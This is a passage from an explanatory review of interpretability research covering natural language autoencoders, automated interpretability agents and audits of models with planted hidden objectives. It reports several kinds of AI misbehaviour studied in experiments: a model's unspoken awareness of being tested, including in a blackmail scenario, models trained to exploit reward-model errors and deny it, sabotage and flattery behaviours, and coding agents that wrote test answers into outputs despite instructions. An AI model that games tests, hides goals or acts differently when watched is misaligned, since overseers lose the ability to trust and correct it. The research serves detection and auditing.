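The explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers take this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone. The graph supports the account of where 491 came from, but it doesn't settle whether the model was being deceptive. The main evidence on that question is still the NLA's own text.

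### Awareness of being tested

Safety tests are less informative if a model behaves well only because it recognises them. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair, which gives it a chance to blackmail him. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 chose not to, and its written reasoning showed no suspicion that it was being tested. But an explanation from the NLA included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

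To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and explained the activations at those tokens. A language model judged whether each explanation showed awareness of being tested, and it agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 explanations. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one of its 50 explanations did.

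By this measure, awareness was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never expressed it in words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives 16% for a test of destructive actions during coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. For ordinary conversations with Claude, the figure was below 1%.

The counting rule makes small errors look larger. If each explanation had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one among 50 would be:

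1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

An error rate of 0.6% would be enough to produce the 26% for SWE-bench Verified. The low figure for ordinary conversations is evidence against so many false alarms, but programming problems differ from ordinary conversations in other ways. Transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, are a closer comparison. The NLA's explanations indicated awareness in two of 50 such transcripts, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

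The researchers also tried to change the model's belief that it was being tested, to see whether the measure would change too. Steering the activations towards a direction associated with being tested raised the measure, and steering away from it lowered the measure, on all six evaluations they tried. In a separate experiment, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. For instance, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in a lab. The measure stayed the same or fell in every case, though several differences were small enough to be noise.

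These checks support using the measure to compare tests, but they don't show that the target had concluded it was being tested. The verbaliser is a capable language model, so it could recognise the style of a test from information in the activation and add the conclusion itself. A more realistic prompt would also make the verbaliser less likely to do this. The steering experiment is only partly independent, because the researchers calculated the direction from a prompt that told the model it was being tested.

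The measure also misses cases where the model suspects a test. On the blackmail test, it was lower than the rate at which the model openly stated its suspicion, partly because it sampled only 50 tokens from a response thousands of tokens long. But even the explanations for tokens next to an open statement of suspicion did not mention it. Explanations that don't mention suspicion are therefore weak evidence that a model believes the scenario is real.

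### How often the explanations are wrong

An NLA's explanations often contain confabulations. For a passage about Korean historical records, the Opus 4.6 NLA correctly identified the subject but wrongly described the text as naming a particular source. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out claims about the input text and check each one. According to a later study of how robust NLAs are, about 64% of the claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details. A claim counted as plausible if it was true of the text, as when an explanation described a passage about greyhounds as being about dogs.

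Anthropic's researchers therefore read the explanations for their themes. They also give more weight to a claim that appears at several neighbouring tokens, since true claims recur more often than false ones. This rule of thumb is useful, but neighbouring activations come from nearly the same text, so the same mistake can recur too.

All these figures are for claims about the input, which a reader can check. Nobody has a comparable error rate for claims about what the model believes or intends, which are the claims that make an NLA worth using.

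Released NLAs for smaller models do much worse. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested the four that Anthropic published. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the NLAs' explanations were unsupported or contradicted by the text. Yet the explanations contained a lot of information. A language model given only an explanation and ten possible continuations of the original text chose the right one at least 96% of the time.

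One example shows how both can be true. The text was "Jonn Hart is a stage name his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell". The NLA's explanation gave the person's real name as "Kristopher Ellis", then "Scott Gellell", then "Tracy Ellzell". All three names are wrong, but a reader can tell from this that the text reveals someone's real name, and two of the surnames end like the correct one. The reconstructor may be able to use this partly correct information.

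An informal experiment by an independent researcher suggests that the false details in an NLA's explanations carry much of the information that the reconstructor needs. In an NLA for Qwen 3.6-27B, about 90% of the names, numbers and quotations in the explanations had no support in the text. Replacing them with others of the same kind lowered the FVE by 0.22, while changing the topics and style lowered it by only 0.07.

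More training doesn't solve the problem. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their Claude NLAs. One might have expected it to fall gradually, because they found that deleting a true claim usually harms reconstruction more than deleting a false one. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims and writing faults both increased as reconstruction improved.

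### Starting from false descriptions

If reconstruction encouraged true explanations, training should be able to correct an NLA that starts out with false ones. The same robustness study tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's published code.

The researchers first added a harmless sentence, "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", to every one of Claude's summaries, and the verbaliser learned to repeat it. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence within the first 100 of about 780 steps. They then had Claude work a love of Carthage into the summaries, which is harder to separate from the rest of the text. After 200 steps, only 0.6% of explanations mentioned Carthage. An explanation has limited space, and words that don't vary with the activation give the reconstructor no information.

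In the main experiment, the researchers told Claude to write statements that were related to the text but false. For example, for a passage about a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. The researchers trained one NLA from these false descriptions and a control from normal ones. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the explanations that each NLA gave for 1,000 new texts.

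| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE before reinforcement learning | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims before reinforcement learning | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs reached nearly the same FVE, but true claims were about eleven times as common in the control. A high FVE therefore shows that the text varies with the activation in a way the reconstructor has learned, but it is not evidence that the explanation is true. If a verbaliser described every text about dogs as being about cats, and vice versa, a reconstructor trained on those descriptions could still recover the activations.

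Claude's descriptions were not entirely false, because Claude almost always quoted the last word of the passage correctly, even when told to invent everything. That word seems to matter a great deal, since another NLA trained only on the part of the description about the end of the text reached an FVE of 0.67. The false-start NLA may have relied on a few accurate words in otherwise invented descriptions. That would make its high FVE less surprising, but the FVE would still not be evidence for the rest of the explanation.

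The experiment was small, using one fairly old model with 7 billion parameters and a fifth of the documents that Anthropic used. Even the control made far fewer true claims than the Opus 4.6 NLA, which had a lower FVE of 0.61. A larger model might recover better from starting with false descriptions, but nobody has tested this, and no developer would choose to start that way.

But the result matters for ordinary NLAs. Claude can describe a text accurately because it has read it, but it has to guess what the target is thinking. If those guesses are wrong in a consistent way, this experiment gives little reason to expect reinforcement learning to correct them.

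Mathematics problems provide a related test because a model that answers immediately must do any intermediate steps internally. In an informal study of about 900 competition problems, explanations from released NLAs sometimes included a relevant formula or number but rarely a coherent solution. Activations reconstructed from these explanations were also no more accurate than those reconstructed from descriptions invented using the problem and the model's answer. Any reasoning in the explanations may therefore have come from the verbaliser rather than the target.

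### One false claim among true ones

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether a reconstructor can distinguish a true explanation from a nearly identical false one. It used a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and scored each explanation by the angle between the activation reconstructed from it and the real activation.

The correct explanation won all 320 comparisons against explanations of other conversations. It won only 60.2% of comparisons against a version of itself with one claim changed. With 35 conversations, the uncertainty range included the 50% expected from guessing.

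One edit changed only the word "trademark" to "copyright" in an explanation. Edits of this size increased the angle between the reconstructed activation and the real one by 0.06 degrees on average. Rewording an explanation while keeping every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees. The angle was already about 22 degrees before any edits, so a single false claim made almost no difference.

The test assumes that the NLA's original explanation is true, which is doubtful because Lek and colleagues found that 93% of claims from the released NLA for this model had no support in the text or contradicted it. If the original claim and its replacement are both false, even a good judge of truth would score near 50%. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well a reconstructor would separate true claims from false ones if the original claims were reliable. It does show that the reconstruction score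 barely changes when a single claim is changed, so the score can't be used to check explanations one claim at a time.

### Attempts at repair

One proposal is to reward accuracy directly. The independent researcher who studied Qwen 3.6-27B added a second reward for the share of names and numbers in an explanation that also appear in the original text. After 800 further steps, this share rose from 12% to 42%, and the FVE was almost unchanged. The check counts only exact matches, so it rewards the verbaliser for copying words from the text. It cannot test claims about the model's reasoning, which have no matching words in the text.

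Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task instead. They argue that a single best guess leaves out some useful information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. The explanation "horizontal" rules out up and down, but the average of left and right is zero, the same as the average of all four directions. The best single guess therefore doesn't improve, and the verbaliser gets no reward for a true and informative statement.

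In their version, called Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a copy of the activation with random noise added, and has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies halfway between "right" and "up", the word "horizontal" settles which is correct, and the verbaliser earns a reward. The share of claims that were unsupported or contradicted fell on all three models:

| Target model | Anthropic's released NLA | Same method, retrained | Flow-NLA |
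|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | none released | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The explanations were about as informative as before. But most claims were still unsupported, and the new reward may not account for all of the improvement, because the runs also had technical differences. Flow-NLA also doesn't directly reward truth.

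Denamganaï suggests training the verbaliser to write explanations that separate true accounts from similar false ones, which would address the weakness he measured. This training would require a reliable supply of true accounts, and there is none for a model's intentions. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) proposes having a model turn the activation into text without reference to any question, then evaluating that text in a separate step. This prevents a leading question from influencing the description, but the description can still be wrong.

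### Using an NLA on a changed model

Developers often fine-tune a model after training it, and making a new NLA for every version would be expensive. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether NLAs made for the original models still work on fine-tuned versions. It used twelve fine-tuned models that hinted at the word "moon", "ship" or "snow" without saying it. The NLAs named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions.

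The target never writes the secret word, so the verbaliser can't copy it from nearby text, though it might guess the word from the hints. An investigator who did not know the word would also have to pick it out from the other words the NLA produced. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs in a harder search of this kind, giving them to auditing agents, which are language models that look for hidden faults in a target.

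NLAs can also label SAE features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a post on the Neuronpedia website, Lin and Chanin (2026) report giving a verbaliser a feature's direction in place of an activation. Some of the resulting descriptions matched the texts that activated the feature, and the method needs no example texts. Lin and Chanin describe the trial as unscientific and don't know why it sometimes works. They also tried the reverse, giving a feature's existing label to the reconstructor, but the result was almost always far from the feature's actual direction.

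## Can AI agents carry out interpretability research on their own?

A labelling pipeline or an NLA describes the data that researchers give it. If the description is doubtful, someone has to think of a new experiment, run it and decide what the result means. Interpretability agents try to do this themselves, using tools that run code on the target model.

### Functions with known answers

Nobody has the full correct description of a neuron in a real model, which makes an agent's answers hard to grade. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) therefore tested agents on more than 2,000 artificial functions whose descriptions were known. An agent could run a function on any input but not see its code. Some functions did arithmetic or rearranged letters. Others imitated parts of a language model, for example by giving high scores to words about one subject or returning a country's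 capital. Some had a hidden exception, such as returning "undefined" for every country in South America.

In one run, GPT-4 had to find the subject of a function that scored words between 0 and 1. Of its first six words, only "car" scored highly, at 0.98. GPT-4 then tried other means of transport, and "bus" scored 0.98 and "motorcycle" 0.95, while "airplane", "boat" and "helicopter" scored almost zero. It concluded that the function responded to ground transportation vehicles. The correct answer was road transport, which GPT-4 could have inferred because "train" had scored only 0.13.

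In another run, the function's output dropped from 9.7 to 0.7 as the input passed about 6. GPT-4 sensibly tested every whole number from −50 to 50, and the output at 5 was still 8.05. Yet it reported that the drop happened between −6 and 0. Its code would still count as a success, because its average squared error is about 4% of the average squared output, below the 10% limit.

Even with this tolerance, GPT-4 wrote successful code for only 33% of the numeric functions. It succeeded on 23% of the functions on letters, where the code had to reproduce the output exactly. A second language model marked GPT-4's verbal descriptions by using each one to pick the matching example out of three, so guessing would score about 33%. The descriptions scored 82% for letters, 78% for relations such as countries and capitals, and 56% for words about a subject. Overall, the GPT-4 agent failed to describe 48%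 of the functions adequately. The weaker Llama 2 models often invented a function's output without running the function.

Schwettmann and colleagues also tested GPT-4 with ten fixed examples and no experiments. It scored 89% on words about a subject, far above the agent's 56%, but two of the ten examples came from the right subject, which is a large hint. Agents tended to start with simple words such as "apple" and "dog", from which they could learn nothing about a function that responds only to arachnids. When GPT-4 had the examples and could also experiment, it scored 89% on subjects and 92% on relations, so its experiments were useful on relations once it had good examples to start from.

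### Experiments on image models

The same group at MIT then built MAIA, an agent that studies neurons in image models (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024, *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*). MAIA uses GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, to write short programs. These programs find the 15 images in a large collection that most activate a neuron, generate new images from a text prompt, or edit an existing image.

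*MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, a news article from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, gives an example. The images that most activated one neuron showed people in formal clothes, with close-ups of chins and necks, so those images alone could not show whether the neuron responded to chins or ties. MAIA separately tested facial expressions, chins and neckties as explanations. Adding a bow tie to a picture of a face increased the activation.

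Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA on 100 neurons from each of three image models. Human experts described a quarter of these neurons using the same tools as MAIA. GPT-4 then turned every description into prompts for images that should or should not activate the neuron, and the researchers measured how the neuron responded to the images. MAIA's descriptions predicted the responses better than those of MILAN, an older system that describes a fixed set of images in one pass, and often as well as the experts' descriptions did. But because the test images were based on the descriptions, they would probably not include something that activates a neuron if MAIA, MILAN and the expert had all overlooked it.

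MAIA sometimes wrongly confirmed its first hypothesis or drew a conclusion from very few images. To reduce these errors, the researchers let it send images to a fresh copy of GPT-4V with no record of the earlier experiments. They found that MAIA still needed human steering.

Researchers have continued to use MAIA's design. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a successor that can write code more freely and reuse the results of earlier experiments. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses MAIA itself, instructed to conclude after 25 rounds, to label visual concepts.

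### An agent at work on a circuit

Circuits in language models are a harder test, because the agent has to explain what a part contributes to a task as well as what activates it. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues built an agent to do this using Claude Opus 4.1. They tested it on six circuits that other researchers had already explained, each with between 8 and 64 parts. One was the GPT-2 Small circuit for "Mary" and "John", without its eight backup heads. The agent received a list of each circuit's parts and had to work out what each one did.

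The agent could look at which tokens a head attends to, and it could patch a part's output from one prompt into another. It could also use the logit lens, which converts an activation from the middle of the network directly into next-token probabilities. The published record of one run shows how it studied head 9 in layer 9, one of the name movers in the "Mary" and "John" circuit:

1. **It examined the first results.** At the final "to", the head directed 81% of its attention to "Joseph" when Gregory was giving something, and 87% to "Ryan" when Kenneth was. The logit lens showed that the head's output made the attended name very likely to come next.
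2. **It listed five hypotheses.** For example, the head might find the recipient of a gift, or the person who isn't acting, whatever the verb. It might also simply favour whoever comes first in "X and Y".
3. **It designed experiments to separate them.** To see whether giving mattered, it wrote new prompts such as "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to". It also swapped the order of the names, tried three people instead of two, and planned a patching test.

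The agent repeated this cycle until it concluded that the head identifies the person who is not acting and promotes that person's name as the recipient. In its patching tests, replacing the head's output lowered the probability of the right name by 0.08 to 0.16. The head did not respond the same way to companies.

Much of this agrees with Wang and colleagues' account, but the agent credits the head with ruling out the other name, which the S-inhibition heads do. The agent examined each part separately, so it was unlikely to discover this. It also concluded that the head carries structural information rather than the identity of a name, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that name movers copy the name they attend to.

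The agent made 6,382 tool calls across all six circuits. It averaged 14.2 calls and 4.5 rounds per part. Claude then grouped parts with similar descriptions, and GPT-5, as the judge, matched each of the agent's explanations to a published one.

### Why choosing its own experiments did not help

The researchers compared the agent with a one-shot system. The one-shot system gave Claude the results of a standard set of experiments, with the patching prompts chosen at random, and asked for an explanation straight away. Both systems came fairly close to the published explanations, but neither matched them consistently. Overall, the agent did no better than the one-shot system.

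Follow-up experiments may still be useful despite this result. The judge only had to choose among two to seven published explanations for each circuit, so a vague answer could score as well as a precise one. For example, the agent discovered that one head ignores companies, but this detail did not raise its score. Haklay and colleagues list as a pitfall that scoring only the final answer ignores how a researcher reached it, and they consider the ability to revise a hypothesis a key advantage of the agent. But a better method should eventually lead to better explanations, and this study did not measure any improvement.

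Another pitfall is that the published answers may be wrong or incomplete. An earlier study of the "Mary" and "John" circuit in Pythia-160M had described head 6 in layer 2 as a previous token head, but the agent did not consistently find that pattern. The researchers then ran the head on 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The head clearly tends to attend to the previous token to some extent, so the label is doubtful rather than simply false. But a system that reported this accurately would score lower for disagreeing with the published answer.

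They found similar problems in a circuit that tracks which object is in which box. The original study described a large group of heads as fetching the right object, but in a check of 500 examples, some of these heads did not behave as described.

### Remembering the answer

The answer may also have been in an agent's training data. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the "Mary" and "John" circuit, without letting it run experiments or use the web, it listed all three name movers and all four S-inhibition heads by layer and number.

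Memorisation would have been easy to miss. Claude did not say while working that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations did not use the original paper's vocabulary. Its answers also contained mistakes, which could suggest that it was not reciting. The clearest sign of memorisation was a one-shot explanation of head 9 in layer 9 that used the paper's term "name mover".

Claude said it did not recognise the task of tracking objects in boxes, but its guess about the circuit's mechanism was broadly consistent with the published one. Researchers have described only a few types of circuit, so an informed guess has a good chance of being right.

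To find out how far Claude relied on its experiments, the researchers corrupted the results before Claude saw them:

noisy result = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

The results are genuine at α = 0 and entirely shuffled at α = 1. If Claude were only reciting, its accuracy would stay the same as α increased. For both systems, accuracy changed little while α was below about 0.7, then fell substantially.

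The stability below 0.7 could mean that Claude filled the gaps from memory or that it found the pattern despite the noise. Suppose a head gives 85% of its attention to the right name, and the shuffle moves this to a random word. At α = 0.7, the right name still gets about 0.26 and the random word about 0.60. The random word looks more important in a single prompt, but it changes over ten prompts while the right name stays at about 0.26, so a careful reader could still identify the right name.

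The drop above 0.7 shows that Claude did not simply ignore its evidence, but not how well Claude would have done on the real results if it had not read the paper.

### Swapping weights between heads

Haklay and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, giving one the weights of the other should hardly change the model's output. A head has one set of weights that determines which tokens it attends to (KQ) and another that determines what information it passes on (OV). The researchers swap each set separately between two heads and compare the model's next-token probabilities before and after:

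distance = ½ × (√JSD(KQ) + √JSD(OV))

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows the more they differ. The researchers averaged the distances over 40 prompts.

They then checked whether each system had put similar heads in the same group, using a standard measure called the silhouette score. For a head whose average distance is a from the others in its group and b from the heads in the nearest other group, the score is:

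silhouette = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

If a is 0.1 and b is 0.4, the score is 0.75. If the head is closer to another group than to its own, the score is negative. The table gives the average over all heads, and for the two systems the average over repeated runs.

| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | One-shot system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" and "John", GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
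| "Mary" and "John", Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colours of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems did better than random grouping and usually worse than the human researchers. Neither consistently beat the other, so the one-shot system's good results were not due only to a lenient judge. On four of the five tasks, runs with a higher silhouette score tended to agree more with the published groups. This suggests that the score measures something real, and researchers could use it to choose the best of several runs.

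The measure tests how an agent groups the heads, not how it describes them, so an agent could group the three name movers together and describe all three wrongly without lowering its score. The measure could also make heads that do the same job look unrelated. Two heads in different layers might do that job with information in different forms, and swapping their weights would then damage the output.

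### Circuits with no published answer

Testing agents on circuits that nobody has written about rules out memorisation more directly. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, assembled 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to carry out known programs. One of them outputs, at each token, the fraction of tokens so far that were "x". The program shows what each part should do. In this example, an MLP marks every "x" and an attention head combines the marks. The benchmark has 163 labelled parts and leaves out the "Mary" and "John" task because agents may remember it.

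HyVE, an AI agent, observes one part of a circuit, proposes a hypothesis about it and writes a test plan that specifies in advance which result would support or refute the hypothesis. It then writes and runs the code for the test. If the result refutes the hypothesis, HyVE adds the hypothesis to a list of rejected ideas and tries another. At the end, it assigns each part to one of five categories, describes it in words and explains what the whole circuit does. Two language models scored the descriptions, and the lower score counted.

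| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3 Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts in the right category | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Circuits with the right overall task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The category scores overstate the agents' ability. Of the 163 parts, 72 belong to one category, so an agent that always chose it would score 44%. Qwen put two thirds of the parts in the right category but wrote poor descriptions of them.

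All the models except Qwen usually started from hypotheses that fit their observations. More of the failures came later, from incomplete test plans, broken code and hypotheses that the agent never resolved. GPT-5.4 wrote the soundest plans, but almost half of its code failed to run. Better coding models will probably make fewer coding errors. An incomplete plan is harder to notice, because its code may run without errors and still fail to test the hypothesis.

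These circuits have only two parts on average. Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a ten-part circuit that Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight parts correctly, and GPT-5.4 explained six correctly and three partly. This is encouraging for a circuit that nobody designed, but other researchers had already published it, so the agents may have had some information about it.

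### Finding features worth explaining

In all the tests on circuits, the researchers told the agent which parts to study. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando built a system that also looks for the parts to study. If a user asks for features related to Spanish, for example, an agent called the finder runs the target model on Spanish and non-Spanish texts and tests whether each SAE feature activates differently. Among 10,000 features, about 500 would pass a 5% significance test by chance, so the finder corrects for the number of tests and also requires a large difference. A language model then screens the candidates and keeps 0.2% to 4% of them.

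A second agent writes several descriptions of a chosen feature. For each description, it invents 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, then runs them all through the model. An ordinary one-pass method labeled one feature in Gemma 2 as being about knowledge and understanding of technology. After testing, the agent found that the feature responded to informal French, which happened to appear in texts about technical problems. For another feature, descriptions involving equations and medical research did about equally well, so the system reported that the feature seemed to have several meanings.

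These examples are better evidence for the method than the rate at which a revised description ranked first. The agent could revise a description up to four times, and that rate counted a win by any revision. If the original and four revisions were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time by luck, which is close to the best rate the system achieved. Luck would explain less if the revisions were nearly identical, as they often were in the French example. A fairer test would compare the original with only the final revision, on new texts.

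### Models that another AI can read

Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, used agents to design new models that would be easy for an AI to interpret. They observe that AI agents now do much of the work in data analysis, while the available tools produce charts and summaries for people.

The models in question predict a number from a table, such as a price from the features of a house. Each can print a description of itself as text. To score a model, the researchers show GPT-4o only this text and ask questions about the model's behaviour. For example, a simple model might print:

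y = 2.98·x₀ + 1.97·x₁ + 0.03·x₂ + 0.01

GPT-4o then has to work out the model's prediction when x₀ is 2 and the other inputs are 0. The answer is 5.97. Other questions are about which input matters most, or which input value would produce a given output. There are 200 tests, and a model's score is the share that GPT-4o passes.

A coding agent, either Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, repeatedly rewrote the model's program, each time measuring the model's accuracy on 65 data sets and its score on 43 of the tests. Across nine runs, the agents produced 467 models. One of the best, HingeEBM, was nearly as accurate as TabPFN, the most accurate existing model in the comparison. GPT-4o passed 71% of the 157 unseen tests when it read HingeEBM's description and 17% when it read TabPFN's.

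Some of the agents cheated by writing test answers into the descriptions of several models, although the researchers had told them not to. These models scored well on the 43 tests that the agents could see and much worse on the hidden tests. Without the hidden tests, the researchers might have mistaken these models for readable ones.

Singh and colleagues then gave ten of the new models to four data-analysis agents and asked them a research question about each of 13 data sets. GPT-4o rated the quality of the agents' analyses by comparing them with analyses by human experts. The ratings rose by 8% for the strongest agent and 73% for the weakest. Recommending existing packages of readable models made little difference, so the gains did not come merely from pointing the agents to a package.

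The researchers say it is unclear how well their score measures what people can interpret, and they did not test the models on people. There is some reason for optimism, because the agents mostly succeeded by keeping descriptions short, with shallow decision trees, few inputs and rounded numbers, which also makes models easier for people to read. But some of the tests involve 20 inputs, and most people are far less likely than a language model to work through a formula of that size.

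HingeEBM also differs from the readable models that Rudin recommends, such as the CORELS rules for predicting arrest, where the printed rules are the complete model. HingeEBM prints a simplified linear equation but uses a more detailed formula to make its predictions, so the printed equation is only an approximation, as with LIME.

If an AI reads the model and then reports to a person, the person understands only the report. This may still be useful to an analyst. For instance, one of the new models helped agents notice a small effect of gender on mortgage decisions, which a report could point out. But the score measures only the step from the model to the AI. A person who can't check the model's description has to trust the AI's account of it.

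### Choosing questions and judging results

These systems automate different amounts of the research. The table separates the choice of question from the experiments and from the final judgement.

| Study | Question | Experiments | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwettmann and colleagues | Researchers | Agent | Known answers, with a language model for descriptions |
| Rott Shaham and colleagues | User | Agent | The neuron's response to new images |
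| Haklay and colleagues | Researchers | Agent | Published answers, with GPT-5 as judge |
| Khan and colleagues | Researchers | Agent | Known programs, with two language models as judges |
| Marin-Llobet and Ferrando | User names a topic, agent finds features | Agent | Seven measures chosen by the researchers |
| Singh and colleagues | Researchers | Agent | Tests written by the researchers, with GPT-4o answering |

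Agents chose and ran the experiments in every case, but people had often decided much of the method beforehand. For example, the instructions for the six-circuit agent required it to use patching and explained what a rise or fall in probability would mean.

No agent chose a research question entirely by itself. The finder comes closest, since it can pick a few features out of thousands, but someone first had to ask about Spanish. A good researcher also notices when an unexpected result deserves its own study. In the Pythia circuit, the agent's results did not fit the published label, but the human researchers, not the agent, realized the label might be wrong and tested the head on 150 new texts.

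The agents' mistakes are easiest to document when they judge results. GPT-4 tested the right numbers but misread them, and MAIA sometimes accepted its first idea too readily. More experiments would not have corrected these errors, because the agents already had the evidence or stopped looking for it. Two precautions described above address this directly. HyVE has to state what would refute a hypothesis before it sees the result, and MAIA can have a model that hasn't been given the hypothesis describe the images. Human scientists use similar precautions against their biases.

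Checking everything the agent did would mean reading 6,382 tool calls, which few people would do. Researchers can mark an agent's answers automatically when they already know how the network works or have planted a hidden behaviour in it themselves. When nobody has explained the network, they have to decide whether to believe the agent, and even reading a sample of its experiments is slow and needs an expert.

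## Do these explanations help to predict behaviour or find hidden faults?

When researchers plant a fault in a model, they know what an investigator should find. They can then test whether an explanation is useful, which is a stricter test than whether it is accurate. A label such as "recipes with chocolate" may predict a feature's activity perfectly and still add nothing for an investigator who has read the recipe. To measure usefulness, researchers give an investigator the same task with and without a tool:

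uplift = success rate with the tool − success rate without it

A tool that produces accurate but obvious descriptions has zero uplift, or negative uplift if its output distracts the investigator from better evidence.

### A model trained to keep a secret

Developers often train chatbots partly to produce responses that score highly with a reward model, a second AI system that imitates human judgement. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an auditing game, a contest involving a model that exploited errors in those scores.

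One group of researchers invented 52 errors in reward models, such as giving high scores to any recipe containing chocolate. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku about all 52 through made-up documents, then trained it to exploit 47. The model also exploited the other five. The 52 behaviours have nothing in common except that the model had learned that reward models score them highly, so this was good evidence that it was pursuing high scores. The researchers also trained it never to admit that it was pursuing them.

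Four teams who knew none of this then investigated the model. All could chat with it, but one team had no access to its training data. After investigating freely, the teams learned of one odd behaviour and had to explain its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. Only the three teams with access to the training data succeeded.

In the best-performing team, a single researcher found the revealing documents in 90 minutes. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, then looked through the active SAE features until it found one for errors in reward models. The researchers found the same kind of documents by searching the training data for texts with a similar meaning to the sentence, so the team's success is not clear evidence that the SAE had extracted knowledge from the model.

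The SAE had a clearer advantage when the researchers started from an omelette recipe to which the model had added chocolate. A search for similar texts found only more recipes, whereas the SAE showed that features for reward-model errors were active as the model wrote. Switching these features on and off confirmed that they caused the model to add the chocolate.

Some methods needed no access to the model's internals. In one, the researchers had the model write the user's messages as well as its own. This made it less likely to hide the secret, probably because it had learned to hide it only when writing as the assistant.

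Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from a comparison of four teams. The game also had a small set of documents that explained the whole fault, and developers can't expect to find such a set for a fault that nobody planted.

### Agents in the same game

A human team can play the game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer, but AI agents can start afresh as often as researchers like. In July 2025, Anthropic reported results for an investigator agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent solved the game in 13% of runs under realistic conditions. Its main weakness was fixating on an early hypothesis, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

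Extra attempts would help even if no single investigation improved. If each run has a 13% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of four succeeds is:

1 − 0.87⁴ ≈ 43%

The pool also contains wrong answers, so the system that combines the findings still has to recognise the right one.

Interpretability tools and data search were both key to the agent's wins. But the researchers developed and tested the agent on the same game, so it may do worse on others. The agent also had more trouble than people do keeping track of a long investigation, so the results do not show which tools would help a human auditor.

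The game has only one model, which has a hidden goal, so it can't show how often an investigator would report a hidden goal in a model that has none. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two harmless models for this reason. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of the harmless ones. But the test covered only five models, and the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment.

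### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Success on one test model may depend on how its developers made it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, therefore built 56 test models from Llama 3.3 70B. There are 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, or praising work only when the user is a researcher at Anthropic. Each behaviour appears in four models, which differ in two ways:

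- **How the model learned the behaviour.** Half of the models trained on example conversations, and half on 40,000 invented documents that describe the behaviour.
- **How it learned not to confess.** Half trained on conversations from which the researchers had removed any confession. The other half also received the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, which made them more secretive.

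The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, chatted with a model, usually with one additional tool, until it had written 25,000 tokens, and then submitted ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess was right, so wrong guesses were not penalised. With 13 tool configurations and 16 runs for each model, there were about 11,600 investigations.

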